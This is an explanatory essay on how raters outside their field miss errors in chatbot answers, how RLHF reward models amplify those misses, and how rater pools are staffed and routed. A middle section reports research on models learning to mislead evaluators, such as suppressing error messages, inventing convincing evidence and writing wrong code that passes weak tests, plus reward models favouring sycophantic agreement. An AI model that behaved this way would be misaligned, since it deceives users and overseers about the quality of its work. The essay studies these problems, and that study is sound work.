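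Raters can make the same choice for different reasons. The AI's answers were much longer, and 85% contained a list, compared with 4% of the cardiologists' answers. A non-specialist might have chosen an answer with a list because it looked thorough, and a cardiologist because it covered the important points.

A preference also doesn't record what is wrong with the preferred answer. Suppose the AI gives eight sound recommendations and one dangerous dose, while the human gives three sound recommendations and no mistakes. A non-specialist might prefer the AI's answer without noticing the dose, while a cardiologist might notice it and still think the AI's answer was more useful overall. Their votes would be identical, so a developer who collected only votes wouldn't learn about the dose.

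Fujiki and colleagues asked only the cardiologists to rate accuracy, and they did not systematically check the answers for false statements. When they later asked the AI about acoramidis, a drug too new to be in the guideline, it credited the evidence to the ATTR-ACT trial instead of the correct one, ATTRibute-CM. A reader who didn't know the field would have had little reason to doubt the name.

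Out-of-field raters are sometimes harsher than specialists. *When AI speaks like a specialist* reports that specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated the accuracy of answers about the disease at 4.44 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated it at 3.96. If the specialists were right, the other clinicians doubted true statements, which is also a rating error. A rater who flagged every sentence would catch every mistake but wouldn't help anyone tell correct statements from incorrect ones, so researchers measuring error detection need to count both the real errors a person catches and the correct statements they wrongly flag.

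### How errors get past a rater

Raters who cannot judge an answer's content have to rely on other cues, such as fluency. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that people take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable indicators. This works fairly well with human advisers, because someone who can talk fluently about drug interactions has usually studied them. It fails with chatbots, which can write just as fluently when they are wrong.

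*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who asked chatbots about legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users before acting. Others acted on the advice simply because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them.

Specialists can be misled in the same way, at least briefly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote legal judgments as part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None of the models produced a sound judgment, and they sometimes cited statutes that did not exist. At first glance, the judgments looked formally correct even to the jury. The jurors knew enough law to find the faults when they read on, but a layperson could have reread the text several times without finding them.

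Dense tasks seem to make raters rely more on appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of evaluation with tasks from several disciplines. As the tasks became denser and harder to verify, the evaluators relied more on fluency and form, and let well-written wrong answers pass. They also tended to mix up criteria meant to be separate, such as correctness and relevance, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did.

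The evidence on citations is mixed. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from chatbots that could search the web. Citations that supported the claim next to them raised an answer's appeal (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. By contrast, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer citations in total, from more varied sources. They also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list.

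These results may fit together because anyone can see that a citation is missing from the reference list, whatever the subject, but a rater has to open and understand a source to find out whether it supports a claim. Even specialists seldom do this. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts set out to check whether an AI system's citations were correct, though others found wrong ones by accident.

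Omissions, like the missing deadline in Anna's tax advice, can escape even a rater who checks every sentence. Web searches are much less useful for finding omissions than for checking what an answer says. The physicians in Krichevsky and colleagues' study made few outright mistakes, and the three that mattered most were all omissions. In one case, they did not mention that moxonidine, a blood-pressure drug, might be causing a patient's depression. A rater who searched for "moxonidine depression" would probably find the connection in a minute, but only a rater who already suspected the drug would think to search for it.

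This may be why the expert's lead was proportionally larger on the physicians' answers than on ChatGPT's. The expert flagged 12 of the physicians' answers, the advanced evaluator five, and the beginner four. The evaluators' comments show that they counted some omissions as errors. As models make fewer blatant mistakes, their remaining faults may come to resemble the physicians', and out-of-field raters would then miss a larger share of them.

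Raters may also not realize that they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 98 laypeople guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each medical answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet their average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Judging whether an answer is true is a different task, but raters could be similarly overconfident there. A developer can tell raters to skip anything they don't understand, but that only works if they notice that they don't understand it.

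Expertise in another field might not keep raters from missing errors. According to *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026), experts often recognise familiar patterns instead of analysing slowly, which makes them quick and accurate within their specialty. This habit could mislead them just outside it. A US tax lawyer reading an answer about selling a home in Canada would recognise most of the vocabulary and might apply American rules without noticing, whereas a cardiologist would at least know that the subject was outside their field.

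### Expertise or effort?

Most of these studies compare groups that differ in more than expertise. Crowd workers usually earn less than specialists, work faster and have less reason to care about the result. These differences can matter a lot. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the graduates had no special knowledge of the subjects and the questions didn't require any, but the graduates were still much better than the crowd workers at preferring correct answers. If they had been doctors judging medical answers, readers could easily have credited the whole difference to medical training.

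Differences between tasks can also make the effect of expertise hard to measure. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered non-experts' accuracy on an art task from 51% to 34%, and lowered accuracy on a professional dermatology task from 51% to 44%. Expertise may explain why the second drop was less than half as large, but the two groups did different tasks, and the bad advice may simply have been easier to resist in dermatology.

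Using specialists' own judgements as the reference answers can also make specialists look more accurate than they are. Chi and colleagues counted an instance of endorsement only if both trained raters had marked it, so the trained raters had a catch rate of 100% by definition. Specialists do less well when researchers plant the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A lay catch rate of 60% would not be obviously bad next to these figures, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

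Comparing people within one profession removes some of the other differences between them. *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* compared neurologists who specialise in peripheral nerve disease with neurologists who don't. Both groups diagnosed real cases and then saw ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. The non-specialists changed 21.8% of their responses and the specialists 9.1%. The non-specialists' accuracy rose from 63% to 65.4% for the leading diagnosis, and from 77.5% to 81.5% when the other diagnoses they were considering also counted. By that second measure, the specialists' accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 90.8%.

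So neurologists defer to a model more readily outside their subfield. This is partly sensible, since they had more to gain from its suggestions. But their accuracy rose much less than one might expect from the number of diagnoses they changed, so many of the changes probably did not replace a wrong diagnosis with a right one. However, the two groups were different people, and they were diagnosing patients with a model's help, which is not quite the same as rating its answers.

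The cleanest test would have the same experts rate answers both inside and outside their own field. Suppose researchers plant errors in a set of cardiology answers and a set of tax answers, then ask cardiologists and tax lawyers to rate both sets. The invented figures below are the percentages of planted errors that each group catches.

| | Heart answers | Tax answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 70 | 40 |
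| Tax lawyers | 30 | 60 |

On average, the two groups catch 65% of the errors inside their own fields and 35% outside them. The 30-point difference is the effect of field expertise. It would stay the same if the cardiologists were more careful and scored ten points higher on both sets, because both averages would rise by five. It would also stay the same if the heart errors were easier for everyone. The researchers would have to give raters the same pay and time for both sets, and count how often they objected to correct statements.

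None of the studies above had raters look for errors in a chatbot's prose outside their own field. GPQA gives the strongest indication that effort alone isn't enough, because its participants from outside the field were skilled and spent a long time on each question, but their task was to choose among four options.

A second stage could test whether raters missed errors because they lacked the knowledge or because they didn't look. After the raters had finished, the researchers would show them each planted error they had missed and ask whether the sentence was true. For an omission, they would name the missing fact and ask whether the answer should have included it. If most raters then recognised the problem, the developer could keep them and give them more time or help directing their attention. If they still saw nothing wrong, the answer would have to go to someone who knew the field.

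## What does a model learn from raters who cannot see its errors?

A reward model learns what a good answer is only from the raters' choices. When raters overlook an error, they choose between answers on other features, such as length, tone and layout, and training then rewards those features. This does little harm if the raters' mistakes are random, but much more if most raters overlook the same errors and like the same kind of answer.

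### From preference rates to rewards

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance P that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the reward gap g = r(A) − r(B):

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this by giving each answer a positive strength e^r and setting P to A's share of their combined strength.

To find the best-fitting gap, suppose that A won k of n comparisons. The logarithm of the probability of that record is k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P). As g increases, this quantity changes at the rate k − nP, so it peaks where P equals k/n, the share of comparisons that A won. Calling that share p and solving for the gap gives

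r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is positive if A wins more than half the comparisons and negative if it wins fewer. Its sign determines which answer training favours, and its size determines how strongly.

This is the exact fit for a single pair. A real reward model uses one network to score a huge number of answers, so it fits each pair only roughly and relies on features that many preferred answers share.

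### An error that most raters overlook

Suppose a patient asks about a heart drug. One answer is correct but plain, and the other is polished but recommends a dangerous dose. In this invented example, raters who notice the error always prefer the correct answer. Raters who don't notice it prefer the correct answer only 30% of the time, because the other one looks better. If a share d of raters notice the error, the correct answer wins this share of comparisons:

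p = d + 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.7d

If cardiologists notice the error 90% of the time, they prefer the correct answer in 93% of comparisons, and its reward is 2.59 higher than the dangerous answer's. If out-of-field raters notice the error 20% of the time, they prefer the correct answer in only 44% of comparisons. Its reward is then 0.24 lower, so training makes the dangerous answer more likely. The two rewards are equal when raters notice the error about 29% of the time.

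That threshold depends on how attractive the wrong answer is to raters who miss the error. If only 10% of them chose the correct answer, 44% of all raters would have to notice the error for raters to prefer the correct answer overall. If the two answers looked equally good to those who missed the error, any detection would be enough.

Real raters can also prefer the wrong answer more often than the correct one. By Wu and Aji's ratings, the crowd would prefer a short correct answer to a long one with major factual errors in 42% of comparisons, and the graduates would prefer it in 69%. A reward model fitted to the crowd's comparisons would score the correct answer 0.32 lower than the long one, while a model fitted to the graduates' would score it 0.80 higher.

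In the invented example, the developer could add cardiologists to the out-of-field raters. If cardiologists supply a share c of the ratings, raters will prefer the correct answer in a fraction 0.44 + 0.49c of the comparisons.

The effect of the resulting gap on the model's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, which usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The last column below assumes that λ is 0.1 and that the model initially gives the two answers equally often.

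| Cardiologists' share of ratings | Correct answer wins | Reward gap | Model gives the correct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 12% | 50% | about 0 | about 50% |
| 25% | 56% | 0.25 | 93% |
| 50% | 69% | 0.78 | over 99% |
| 100% | 93% | 2.59 | over 99% |

When all the raters come from outside the field, their slight preference for the wrong answer produces a model that gives it 92% of the time. When cardiologists supply just over 12% of the ratings, the ratings favor the correct answer overall, but by so little that training barely discourages the dangerous dose. It would take nearly 10,000 comparisons to reliably tell a win rate of 51% from one of 50%. A reward model that had learned from other questions to score polish slightly too highly could also favor the wrong answer again.

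The 25% row looks reassuring only because the penalty is weak. With λ = 1, the model would answer correctly 56% of the time.

### Random errors and shared ones

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which don't consistently push the ratings in one direction, from systematic errors, which do. Suppose the cardiologists carelessly record the opposite of what they meant in 20% of comparisons. The correct answer's win rate falls from 93% to 76%, and its reward advantage from 2.59 to 1.14. More generally, if raters reverse their intended choices at a rate e, the win rate's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The same answer stays ahead as long as raters do this less than half the time, and more ratings make the estimate more reliable.

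Training can tolerate many random label errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, and reward learning still followed the same trend as with clean labels. The fit was slightly looser, and the researchers suspect that with noisy labels, more data is needed before the trend becomes clear.

Developers can also correct for random errors. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumes that people respond at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when one option is far better. But this correction doesn't help with a shared bias. Applying it to the out-of-field raters' 44% lowers the estimated win rate to 43% and moves the gap from −0.24 to −0.27, so the reward model favours the dangerous answer slightly more.

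Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a shared bias. If some condition shifts the chance of preferring an answer by δ, and it affects a share f of the ratings, the average shifts by f × δ however many ratings there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this calculation for a hypothesis about distressed raters that they have not yet tested with data. The calculation applies equally to raters who lack the same knowledge.

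*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared the two kinds of error. The researchers trained small classifiers on science questions, using labels that contained mistakes. In one version, the mistakes came from a weaker classifier that used some of the same features as the one being trained. In the other, the researchers flipped labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the weaker classifier's labels. The classifier trained on random mistakes became substantially more accurate than its labels. The one trained on the weaker classifier's mistakes became barely more accurate than its labels, and it agreed with the weaker classifier more often than the weaker classifier was right, which suggests that it had learned to copy the mistakes.

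A model can copy a rater's mistake only if it can predict when the rater will make it. Raters who are misled by polished writing make predictable mistakes, because the polish is present in the text.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for simple linear models. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the model can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. They also prove that a developer can't always tell which supervisors to trust without some correct labels, because disagreements show how the supervisors' errors differ but not what they have in common. For example, if every out-of-field rater misses the same dangerous dose, they agree just as they would if they were all right.

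Some simulations of human ratings leave out errors that raters cannot see. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who are more likely to make a mistake when two answers are close in quality. That is reasonable for close calls, where mistakes do little harm. But an answer that recommends a dangerous dose is far worse than the other answer, and raters from outside the field may still choose it.

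### Light and heavy training

Public reward models sometimes favour wrong answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added user pressure, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed got the higher average score.

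They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreement scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's belief. Only the second reason involves missing knowledge, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

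Shapira and colleagues also prove that the effect of light training depends on average rewards, while the effect of heavy training depends on the answers with the highest rewards. These effects can be opposite when raters catch only blatant errors. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 90% contain a hidden error and beat a correct answer 55% of the time, while the other 10% are blatantly wrong and win only 5% of the time.

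The blatant errors lower the average reward for wrong answers to 0.11 below that for correct ones, so very light training makes wrong answers slightly rarer. But with a λ of 0.1, the share of wrong answers rises from 50% to 87%, and almost all of them contain the hidden error. A developer who saw accuracy improve early in training could not assume it would keep improving.

### Does training make errors harder to notice?

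In theory, training on incomplete feedback can reward a model for hiding its failures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees no error message may assume the installation worked, and so prefer the run in which the assistant hid its failure.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if feedback from raters who see only part of what a model does leads to a model that isn't the best possible, that model has at least one of two faults. It makes its results look better than they are, or it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. Out-of-field raters see the whole answer but can't interpret all of it, which could have much the same effect. A model might learn to state a wrong dose confidently, or to pad a correct answer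 because raters undervalue the plain version.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes with the text to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

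For reading, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually written only two or three simple tests.

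The evaluators approved many more wrong answers after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The largest increase for reading was 24.1 percentage points, and the increase for programming was 18.3. The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result, since they used the full three minutes for reading both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence.

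However, the reading experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post for the ICLR conference's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the text that the questions were about. The model in training received only the beginning of the text, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they re-ran the original set-up, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

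They then re-ran the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full text. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was raising its reward at the expense of accuracy. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but restored the original flaws, so the reward model saw none of the text and the model in training saw only the beginning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they again found no sign of this trade-off. The cut-off texts therefore can't fully explain the original result.

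Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment. They found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that the original study shows how often this happens in practice.

Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

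The reply is only partly convincing, because a hurried person who has the text can still check something. In the original experiment, the reward model could not recognise a correct answer and the model in training usually could not find one, whereas in the corrected version both had everything they needed to do so. Rating by people outside their field falls between these two cases, because the raters catch some errors and the model often knows the right answer.

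The evaluators also lacked time, not field knowledge. They were fluent readers with the text in front of them, or programmers judging programs, and more time would probably have helped them. We therefore can't use the rises of 24.1 and 18.3 points to estimate what would happen when evaluators lack field knowledge, as a tax lawyer would when judging answers about heart drugs.

### What automatic checks and rubrics change

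Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. For programming, they rewarded only programs that passed all the tests for a problem, which averaged 34. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than before.

Both programming rewards were automatic, so automation alone did not prevent the misleading programs. The check with two easy tests agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and it missed similar mistakes. A developer who replaces raters with a program still needs someone who knows what to test. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a checkable reward favours wrong answers, someone has specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from ratings that does the same may be reproducing the raters' preferences faithfully.

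Another option is to let raters see what happens after someone follows the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. An AI model gave the ratings during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. At first, they were about equally satisfied with the two assistants (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once they learned whether the product met their needs, satisfaction with the first assistant fell to 2.65, while satisfaction with the second was 3.71.

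People don't need to be experts to see that a television lacks the resolution they asked for. But outcomes help less when they are slow or hard to trace to the advice. Anna would discover the missing tax deadline only after August 2027.

A specialist can contribute before rating begins by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. One criterion might be "warns that the exclusion could lapse after August 2027". Surge AI's tax benchmark uses criteria of this kind. The specialist writes them once, and other people or a model can check many answers against them. If a rubric stated the maximum safe dose of the heart drug and raised out-of-field raters' detection rate from 20% to 80%, the correct answer would win 86% of comparisons instead of 44%.

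But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. A rubric for retirement advice might not include a check for wrongly telling a couple that they aren't married. Training against the rubric would then not penalize that error, and a rater from outside the field might not notice it either.

Human ratings remain most important where no program can determine which answer is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preference data for reward models, found that in over 90% of the pairs with an objectively better answer, the task mostly involved looking up information, maths or code, or general or specialised knowledge. Programs can check much of the maths and code. For some other pairs, only experts in the field could easily tell which answer was better, and the researchers saw models with tools as the only practical alternative to paying them.

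They also found ambiguous or subjective pairs, where even trained annotators could not choose confidently. The people who might receive a condolence letter should judge which of two sounds warmer, and a specialist's opinion may be no better than anyone else's.

For answers that do require expertise, more ratings from non-specialists may add little. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the highest-quality annotations can improve them. In the heart-drug example, another thousand ratings from tax lawyers would only measure the 44% more precisely, while ratings from cardiologists would raise it.

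## How are specialists recruited, and how does an answer reach the right one?

Large AI developers get many of their raters from outside companies, which recruit professionals and sell their work as training data. One of these companies, Mercor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Mercor began as a hiring platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It switched to supplying training data after AI developers kept asking it for people who could produce it.

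The feature follows a woman it calls Katya, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing before AI automated much of that work. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, accepted a background check and installed monitoring software. Her first project, which stopped after two days, was to write sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. In her next project, she rated chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

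An interview about a person's CV can show whether their history is consistent, but it is a weak test of whether they would notice a wrong dose.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, one of several contractors Google uses. GlobalLogic supplies raters for Google's chatbot Gemini and divides them into generalists, who start at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who start at $21. Some super raters work in small groups with highly specialised knowledge. GlobalLogic had 25 super raters in 2023 and later almost 2,000, but after layoffs in 2025 it had about 1,500 super raters and generalists combined. One outside estimate in The Nation (2025) is that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across all its contractors.

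Super raters needed a master's degree or a PhD, according to Tom's Hardware, but degrees don't guarantee recent practice. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people who rate answers outside their full-time jobs, and new graduates with advanced degrees who face a bad job market. A recent law graduate may know the two-year rule in Anna's tax case, but someone who has watched house sales run late for years is probably more likely to think of the deadline.

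Rare fields are hard to staff because each provides too little work for a job. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 ratings a week, and one answer in a thousand is about congenital heart defects. At 15 minutes each, those ten answers take a specialist two and a half hours to rate. A data company can share one specialist among several developers, but it still has to find that specialist and keep them interested.

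Public data on how well rater pools cover such fields is hard to find. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* instead covers the occupations that AI benchmarks test. Of 923 US occupations, 208 have a task with at least five benchmark questions. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations meet that threshold, but among healthcare practitioners only 12 of 89 do. Rater pools could be broader or narrower than the benchmarks, but a company that wanted to test its raters in the other 77 healthcare occupations would find little ready-made material.

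### Claimed expertise and tested expertise

Asking people what they know is the easiest way to check their expertise, but it can be useless. In Hartmann's *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 73 people each labelled 48 Reddit comments according to whether "they" referred to a group, one specific person, or nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt").

| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
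| Crowd workers who declared expertise in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowd workers without that expertise | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The declared experts did no better than the others. Hartmann suspects that the recruitment site's category was too vague, and that many people who ticked "English language" did not realise it meant linguistics. The students did better even though English was their second language and the crowd workers were native speakers. But there were only seven students, and their lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which would have helped.

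Selecting specialists by testing them worked better than asking people whether they were experts. As attention checks, each participant's set included four comments that made sense only after reading the surrounding Reddit thread. Hartmann took the declared experts and the students, removed anyone who did worse than chance on the checks, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people, 18 of them crowd workers, averaged 78.5% accuracy. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they were selected using results from the same session, so lucky guesses raised both their chance of selection and the average.

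The length of a test matters most when real specialists are rare among the applicants. Assume that specialists get 90% of test items right and other applicants get 60%, that one applicant in ten is a specialist, and that the pass mark is 80%:

| Test items | Specialists who pass | Others who pass | Specialists among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 17% | 38% |
| 30 | 97% | 2% | 86% |

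Most people who pass the ten-item test are not specialists, because far more non-specialists apply. The 30-item test mostly fixes this, but a specialist has to write good items and settle the reference answers. A company entering a new field therefore needs at least one expert it already trusts before it can test the others.

AI makes all of these tests easier to cheat on. The best model in Hartmann's study, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, higher than every participant but one. An applicant who pasted the comments into the model would have looked like one of the best linguists in the pool.

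Some raters do use AI once they have the job. In the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors working on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, but Cox gives no count of removals, so the share of ratings affected is unknown. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

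A developer pays a cardiologist the same amount for passing on a chatbot's opinion as for thinking about the question, but a rating copied from a chatbot reflects the chatbot's blind spots. If many raters consult the same few models, they will also make the same mistakes.

Companies try to catch raters who use AI to do their work by having some contractors review the work of others. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software, which one internal document calls unreliable. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so if a rater only chooses between answer A and answer B, the reviewer can check little more than how long the choice took. Hidden test items that the leading models get wrong would probably catch more people, but they are hard to write and go out of date as models improve.

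Another contractor told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. Credential checks can't detect a rater who knows the right answer and withholds it, but repeated test items can.

### When raters get questions they cannot judge

Even specialists will produce bad ratings if they are given questions outside their field, such as tax lawyers rating answers about the heart. Until December 2024, Gemini's raters were instructed to skip questions that needed critical expertise they didn't have, in coding or mathematics for example. Google then reversed the rule. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, the new guideline read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and add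 a note that they didn't know the field.

Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that contractors could no longer skip a task unless the question or answer was missing or contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the question to someone better.

In response, Google told Engadget that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that the combined ratings help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only judging what they understood.

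The reply is partly reasonable, since a tax lawyer can see that an answer about heart drugs is badly organised. But a company that measures its systems with poor ratings may conclude that the worse of two versions is better, even if it never trains on the ratings. The reply also doesn't say what happens to a question after a rater notes that they don't know the field. If the question then goes to a specialist, the new rule does little harm.

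The Guardian investigation suggests that the problem persisted nine months later. One super rater said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently been told to check the accuracy of one on astrophysics and one on mathematics, although he had "no knowledge" of either. Those instructions went further than the 2024 rule, which asked people to rate only what they understood. A writer with less than a week's training had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Another worker's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, for answers of about 500 words.

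These accounts come from a few workers at one contractor, so they don't show how often this happens. Google again told the Guardian that ratings do not directly affect its models. The clearest change since 2024 is that Google's contractors cut 200 workers in 2025, mostly at GlobalLogic. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has been developing an AI model to do the rating.

How much a developer learns from each rule depends on what it does with the ratings. In the earlier heart-drug example, where the dangerous answer was the more polished one, the correct answer won 93% of the time with cardiologists, 44% with out-of-field raters, and 30% with people who missed the dangerous dose. Now give the comparison to 10 cardiologists and 90 out-of-field raters:

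| What the 90 out-of-field raters do | Overall votes | Votes for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All give an overall rating | 100 | 49% |
| A random half skip | 55 | 53% |
| All skip | 10 | 93% |
| All judge style only, and the developer counts this as an overall vote | 100 | 36% |
| All judge style only, and the developer records style separately | 10 | 93% |

Partial rating can give the worst result in the table or tie for the best, depending on how the developer uses the scores. A rater who ignores the medicine and judges only the writing will tend to choose the polished answer. If the developer drops the note and counts that choice as a vote, the result is worse than if everyone had been forced to guess. If the developer keeps the scores separate, it gets the cardiologists' view of the medicine plus 90 opinions about the writing.

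Skipping works well only when the raters who skip are the ones who would have missed the error. If a random half of the raters skip, the correct answer barely wins. If everyone who skipped had missed the dangerous dose, the correct answer's share would be 64%. But raters often don't realise what they have missed, and those under time pressure have a reason to skip long questions they could have judged well.

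When a rater skips a question, the developer learns that it sent the question to the wrong person. A developer that records skips can see which fields its pool of raters lacks, and the note in Google's newer rule could serve the same purpose. Developers should not discard skipped questions, because the model would then get no feedback in the fields where raters are hardest to find.

### Learning to defer

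Skipping relies on raters to recognise what they don't know. Under an approach called learning to defer, a program uses past results to decide who should handle each question. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study the version with several experts, who may be people or AI models. The aim is to send each question to whoever has the lowest expected cost, counting both mistakes and fees:

expected cost of rater j on question x = α × P(j is wrong on x) + β_j

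Here α is the cost of a wrong verdict and β_j is what it costs to use rater j. Suppose three people could judge an answer about a common heart drug. The numbers are invented:

| Rater | Chance of error | Fee | Expected cost if an error costs $20 | If an error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 10% | $6 | $8 | $11 |
| Family doctor | 20% | $3 | $7 | $13 |
| Tax lawyer | 45% | $3 | $12 | $25.50 |

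The family doctor is the best choice when an error costs $20, but the cardiologist is better when it costs $50. The two are equally good choices at $30, where the cardiologist's ten-point advantage is worth the extra $3. So the most knowledgeable person is not always the right one to ask, and a developer can reserve its cardiologists for questions where a mistake would be serious.

The program that makes the choice is called a router. It gives every rater a score on each question and picks the highest. Ideally, training would directly minimise the total cost of these choices. But small changes to the scores usually leave the choice unchanged, and then the cost jumps when a different rater comes out on top. The usual training algorithms need a smooth slope to follow, so researchers minimise a substitute called a surrogate loss. One common version adds up, over all the raters,

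(1 − cost of rater k) × ℓ(k)

where ℓ(k) is small when the router scores rater k well above the rest. If a correct verdict costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, only the raters who were right add anything to the sum. The router therefore learns to give high scores to people who were right on similar questions. Mao and colleagues design new surrogates and prove, under certain conditions, that minimising them also leads to the best routing.

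There are two ways to train a system to defer questions to others. In the single-stage set-up, the developer trains the deferral rule together with a model that can answer questions itself. In the two-stage set-up, the models and people stay as they are, and the developer trains only the router that chooses among them. The two-stage set-up is closer to a rater pool, because a developer can't retrain its human specialists, such as cardiologists.

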